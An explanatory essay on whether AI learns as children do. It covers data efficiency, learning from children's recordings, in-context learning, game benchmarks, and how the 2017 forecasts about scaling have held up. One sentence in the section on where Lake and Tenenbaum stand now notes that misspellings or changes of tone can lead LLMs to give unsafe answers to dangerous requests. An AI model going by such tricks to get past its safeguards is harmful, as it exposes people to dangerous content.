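One claim is that children need fewer words than language models because they can see. Sight does help a network learn words if the network already sees well. But with current methods, a network needs an internet's worth of pictures to see that well, so the data gap is then in images rather than words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* also reports that BabyLM entrants struggled to combine vision and language in a model that learns efficiently.

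Most of what children hear also isn't about anything in front of them. By an automatic rating, only 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame, though comparison with human ratings suggests the true share is nearer 16%. Training on just those utterances raised the best model's score to 88.8%. A child who could tell which utterances to attend to would learn words much more easily. Oppenheimer describes a study by Yu's group that is consistent with this. In it, toddlers' own pointing during picture-book reading reduced uncertainty about word meanings more than their parents' pointing did. The article gives no estimate of how many words of input such behavior saves.

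The models also improve at a different pace from children. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than Frank and colleagues' models were trained on, but they recognize few of the test words. They learn the words very quickly over the next year, while the models improve slowly throughout. Children may spend the first year learning to see and finding out how words work, which would make the words themselves easy to learn, but the study didn't test this.

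### The first thousand days

Raviv and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in November 2026, had far denser recordings but used only the speech. They recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day and have so far modeled eight of the children, using 6 to 27 million words for each child. They trained a separate network for each child, starting from random weights and presenting the speech in the order the child had heard it.

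One part of the network learns to divide the sound into short units, and another learns to predict the next unit. A word counts as learned once the network has predicted its sounds with confidence at least 15 times. The first child's network could distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds after about 15 months of simulated time, and it later learned thousands of words. On a standard checklist of early words, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the children on average.

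That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers set the pace of each network's training using the ages at which that child understood 50 words and knew half the checklist, so the networks were bound to be roughly on schedule. A child counted as having learned a word when a parent reported that the child understood it, whereas a network only had to predict the word's sound and had no access to its meaning. The networks' input was also clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, without the background noise or intonation of the real recordings.

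The study has better evidence that repetition matters. The first child's network learned very little from a single pass through the speech. It did well only when, at the end of each day, it was trained again on samples from earlier days, so that it processed 25 to 30 times as much speech as in a single pass. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way the sleeping brain reactivates recent memories. The amount of speech mattered too. With 30% of each day's recordings, the network learned only 80 of the 649 words on the checklist.

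Vong and colleagues' model went through its 61 hours hundreds of times in random order, whereas a child experiences events once, in sequence. Norman, Lake and Ren (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model on a child's video in a single chronological pass, but let it store and replay earlier material. It performed much closer to a model trained on shuffled data than other methods that learn from a stream did. So a learner can get more from a child's data if it keeps some of it and returns to it. A count of the words a child hears doesn't include any times the child's brain replays them.

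### Learning one new task

People often learn a new game through a few sudden discoveries. Lake and colleagues describe a Frostbite player who notices that jumping on an ice floe changes its color, then that changing colors builds the igloo, then that fish add points and birds take them away. Each discovery adds to the player's small theory of the game, and within minutes the player can play sensibly.

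LLMs also have a quick way to learn, called in-context learning. With it, they roughly matched people on the "wudsy" rules. They needed more examples than people in the number game, but far fewer than a thousand times as many. So for tasks that someone can put into words, most of the gap between people and LLMs in the experience needed per task has closed.

People who objected to the 2017 comparison partly predicted this. They said that a network with enough background would learn new tasks quickly, and an LLM has an enormous background. However, Frank notes that in-context learning seems to appear only at very large scales of training data, while children reason flexibly about new tasks after a few million words. The LLM's speed on a new task depends on its pretraining, which is also what makes it so inefficient by the other measure. MLC likewise learned new grammars quickly only after long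 practice.

Tenenbaum sees this as a basic difference. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he says that "humans are intelligent from the start," first about simple things and later about more complex ones, whereas today's AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart.

Game-playing networks now learn from far less play than they used to, without reading anything. Researchers often limit them to two hours of play per Atari game, about what the professional had in the Frostbite comparison. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109% of the human score across 26 games under this limit. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended. But in 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues also reached human level, with a larger network that doesn't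 plan ahead.

These results weaken the 2017 argument from learning speed, though two hours is still six times as long as Ullman and Tenenbaum practiced. They don't affect the argument from flexibility, since each agent learns only to maximize the ordinary score in one game.

Atari games are a poor test for LLMs, because the internet is full of descriptions of how to play them. In 2025 Lance Ying, Tenenbaum, Gershman and others proposed testing models on games with new rules, and replacing the games regularly so that nobody can train for them. The tests would measure how quickly a player works out a game by exploring it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, similarly uses small interactive games that come without instructions. At its release, people could solve all of the games, while the best frontier models scored below 1%. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so that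 score is a poor guide to what they can do now. But it shows that models which learned well from written examples could still be very bad at working out rules for themselves.

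## Whether human-like abilities can come from scale alone

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman did not expect such gaps to close just because networks grew. LLMs have grown enormously in the nine years since, so we can now judge how well that forecast has held up.

### The 2017 forecast

In 2017 Lake and colleagues left open the possibility that a network could learn the ingredients of human-like abilities from scratch, given enough data. They doubted it because gradient-based learning adjusts only the network's weights and leaves its architecture, the arrangement of units and connections, as a researcher designed it. They wrote that learning the ingredients this way "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

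They suggested two ways around the problem. A program could search through architectures by trial and error, as evolution did, though this would take longer than machine-learning researchers are usually willing to wait. Or researchers could build the ingredients in, or at least give the network a strong bias toward them. Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, wrote in a commentary that an artificial search might be harder than evolution's, because evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world the animals had to live in.

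In their reply to the commentaries, the four authors were firmer. They thought genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality were unlikely to "emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network". They also wrote, "Simply scaling up current methods is unlikely to achieve anything like human intelligence." Neither claim rules out scaling. It has turned out to matter what counts as a generic network or a current method, because both claims depend on it.

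### Innate, learned or symbolic

Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including Matthew Botvinick and co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, broadly accepted the list of ingredients but favored a different way for machines to acquire them. BPL learned letters quickly because its designers had worked out that letters consist of strokes, and programmers of intuitive physics can draw on a mature science. Botvinick and colleagues doubted that anyone could write an equally detailed model of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They preferred machines that learn their own models with little help from an engineer. They also thought that BPL needed less data partly because its designers had built their own experience into it, which they considered a kind of pretraining.

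Steven Hansen, James McClelland and two colleagues objected to built-in symbols. They argued that symbols make a system less sensitive to subtle effects of context, and that the recent advances in computer vision and translation had come from systems without them. They proposed training networks on common tasks such as "follow written instructions" and "incorporate comments from a teacher", so that slow gradient-based learning would produce a network that learns quickly. Companies now train LLMs on tasks much like these after pretraining.

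Elizabeth Spelke and Joseph Blass thought researchers should build more structure into their models. They pointed out that animals without any relevant experience can keep track of an object the first time it disappears behind something. They concluded that a network that gets its structure from massive amounts of data can't plausibly explain how any animal begins to learn.

Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner wanted a larger role for symbols. They argued that people learn largely by analogy, matching the relations in one situation to those in another. They thought that intuitive physics consists of rules such as "the higher the heat, the quicker the water will boil", not simulations. Their models of human analogy needed 10 to 100 relations per example, and they said that neural networks of the time had difficulty with even one or two.

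Lake and colleagues replied that what the ingredients do matters more than where they come from. Whether innate or learned, these abilities are active long before a child learns a letter or plays a video game, and engineers could add them to systems with or without conventional symbols. This answer is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't defend the forecast, which was about one particular origin. Spelke and Blass's evidence doesn't settle whether the forecast is right either, because a machine might acquire through training what a chick has when it hatches.

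### What generic networks have learned

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, relies on attention, which lets information at one position in a text determine which other positions the network draws on. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare this to looking up an address in a computer's memory, which is central to symbolic computing. They attribute recent progress to this architecture and to new training procedures as well as to size. So nobody has simply scaled up the methods of 2017. Lake and colleagues had already named attention as a promising addition to neural networks.

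Still, the transformer is generic in the sense that mattered to Lake and colleagues, because its designers built in no knowledge of objects, forces, goals or grammar. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Lupyan (2025) lists what was enough for learning language: a general-purpose network, a simple rule for reducing prediction error, a way to track associations between distant words, and a large body of text. Lake and colleagues had thought that research on intuitive physics and psychology, which children have before they master language, would first prepare researchers to build machines with language. LLMs became fluent without that preparation, so the doubt about generic networks was mistaken, at least for language.

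Lupyan also has some evidence that pretraining alone is not quite enough. In an informal experiment, adults and GPT-5 wrote sentences meant to be grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers found the two sets about equally meaningless. Models with only pretraining could write implausible sentences but struggled to write meaningless or ungrammatical ones. They seemed to gain this ability from further training on a small set of instructions and answers. That set contained no examples of judging grammar, so the further training had apparently helped the models use knowledge they already had from pretraining.

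### What test results can show

Intuitive psychology is harder to judge. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs, and by early 2023 LLMs could solve some of the standard ones. In one, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The right answer is that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one version, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate.

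That result came from a model that is now old. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble recognizing a faux pas. Ullman has since focused more on what such tests measure. In a 2025 paper, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued that researchers disagree about theory of mind in LLMs largely because they have not made clear whether a model should match people's behavior or the computations behind it.

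Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, explain why a good score can't show whether an LLM uses the same computations as people. In Raven's matrices, for example, a person works out the missing figure in a grid. Other researchers had turned the figures into digits and found that an LLM did about as well as people, but the LLM and the people could have used different steps. Shah and colleagues regard a match in one model as at most a proof of possibility. To learn more, researchers have to compare models that differ in size, architecture or training to find out which differences the match depends on.

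Shah and colleagues note that larger language models do not necessarily predict people's reading times better than smaller ones. Scaling can therefore make a model more capable without making it work more like a person.

Success at difficult intellectual work is strong evidence that a machine can perform well without learning as people do. It doesn't show whether the machine reaches its answers by the same process as a human expert. It also doesn't show that the machine has the full range of human abilities, since a system can be excellent at mathematics and still be slow to work out an unfamiliar game.

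### Where Lake and Tenenbaum stand now

Lake's view of what networks can learn has changed. In 2017 he and his co-authors thought learning-to-learn would work best in a system that already represented things by their parts and causes. MLC's network instead started without built-in rules of composition and acquired some through practice, though critics have found many gaps in what it learned.

Kazuki Irie and Lake broadened the idea in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). They argue that networks often fail at a kind of generalization because ordinary training neither rewards them for improving at it nor lets them practice it. Meta-learning does both without a new architecture.

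Griffiths and colleagues extend this account to LLMs. Predicting the next word in varied text leads a model to pick up new tasks from context, which they regard as a form of meta-learning. They call scale "certainly a factor" in the compositionality of today's networks, but also credit incentives and practice. They mainly argue that networks now show compositionality, productivity and useful inductive biases by the standards researchers apply to people. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence that the human mind works with symbols.

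This is a change of mind about compositionality, which Lake and his 2017 co-authors had thought unlikely to emerge this way. The 2025 paper offers no comparable evidence about intuitive physics or intuitive psychology, the other two abilities in the 2017 forecast.

Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it takes to solve it. Logic and grammar can describe the problem well even if a brain or a network only approximates the solution and contains no explicit rules. In practice, the networks also depend on symbols because they show symbolic abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Children encounter some of these products, but nothing like pretraining on code. Networks trained on a child's amount of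 data do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, and the researchers leave open whether networks could acquire them in a more childlike way.

They also acknowledge that LLMs can be unsystematic in ways that matter. Misspellings or changes in capitalization or tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

Tenenbaum's recent work is closer to the 2017 proposals. In 2023 Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed using an LLM to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, a small formal model of the situation that includes its uncertainties. A separate procedure then draws conclusions from the program. In 2025 Wong, Tenenbaum and others had an LLM assemble a new model for each situation and tested this on stories about sports contests. The method predicted people's judgments better than the same LLM did alone, even when the LLM reasoned step by step.

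Tenenbaum's approach partly addresses the DeepMind researchers' doubt that anyone could build a model of Japanese cuisine by hand. Nobody has to, because the LLM writes the model when someone asks about the cuisine. But the LLM can do this only because of its pretraining, so the approach needs just as much data as an LLM alone.

### Three conclusions about scaling

The boldest conclusion is that the same general method will lead to human-level AI if it is given more parameters, data and computation. This is far more plausible now than it was in 2017. But the leading LLMs don't test it cleanly, because companies have also kept changing what they train the models to do.

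Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes this practice in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). For each skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write example solutions and grading criteria. A model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Patel thinks that most of the recent progress comes from more and better data of this kind, and that models have not become much better at learning from a given amount of data.

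A more cautious conclusion is that gradient-based learning can succeed with different training tasks. Irie and Lake's work and the success of the companies' methods both support this. The main worry is that a model may improve only at what it has practiced, which was MLC's weakness. By contrast, Patel remarks, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

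It is also possible that networks need other components, such as Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs. His results are stronger evidence about how people think than about what machines need, since an LLM may give a correct answer without reasoning as people do.

None of these conclusions requires machines to match people's data efficiency. If that were the goal, making today's models larger would not be enough, and Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper to show why. It estimates a model's prediction error from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

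error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become, and *A* and *B* are constants. When a company divides its computing budget optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. That would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The gap between models and people is at least a factor of thousands. However, the formula describes one general method, and a different way of learning could follow a different curve.

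Patel also explains why the gap may not limit what AI can do. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never finish. An LLM can be trained on all of it, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of later sessions, so even very inefficient training can be worth the money.

But Patel thinks this works best for common tasks, which companies can prepare a model for. Many jobs involve daily problems very different from anything in the training data, and Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. Millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

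Mathematics is unusually easy to practice because a computer can check each attempt at a formal proof. Data efficiency probably matters most where practice is expensive and feedback is slow, as for a robot in someone's home.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then use the automated research to find a more efficient way to learn. Lake and colleagues noted in 2017 that people rather than algorithms were doing the creative search for new architectures. If LLMs take over that search and succeed, scaling will have led to human-like learning indirectly, by producing LLMs that discover another method.
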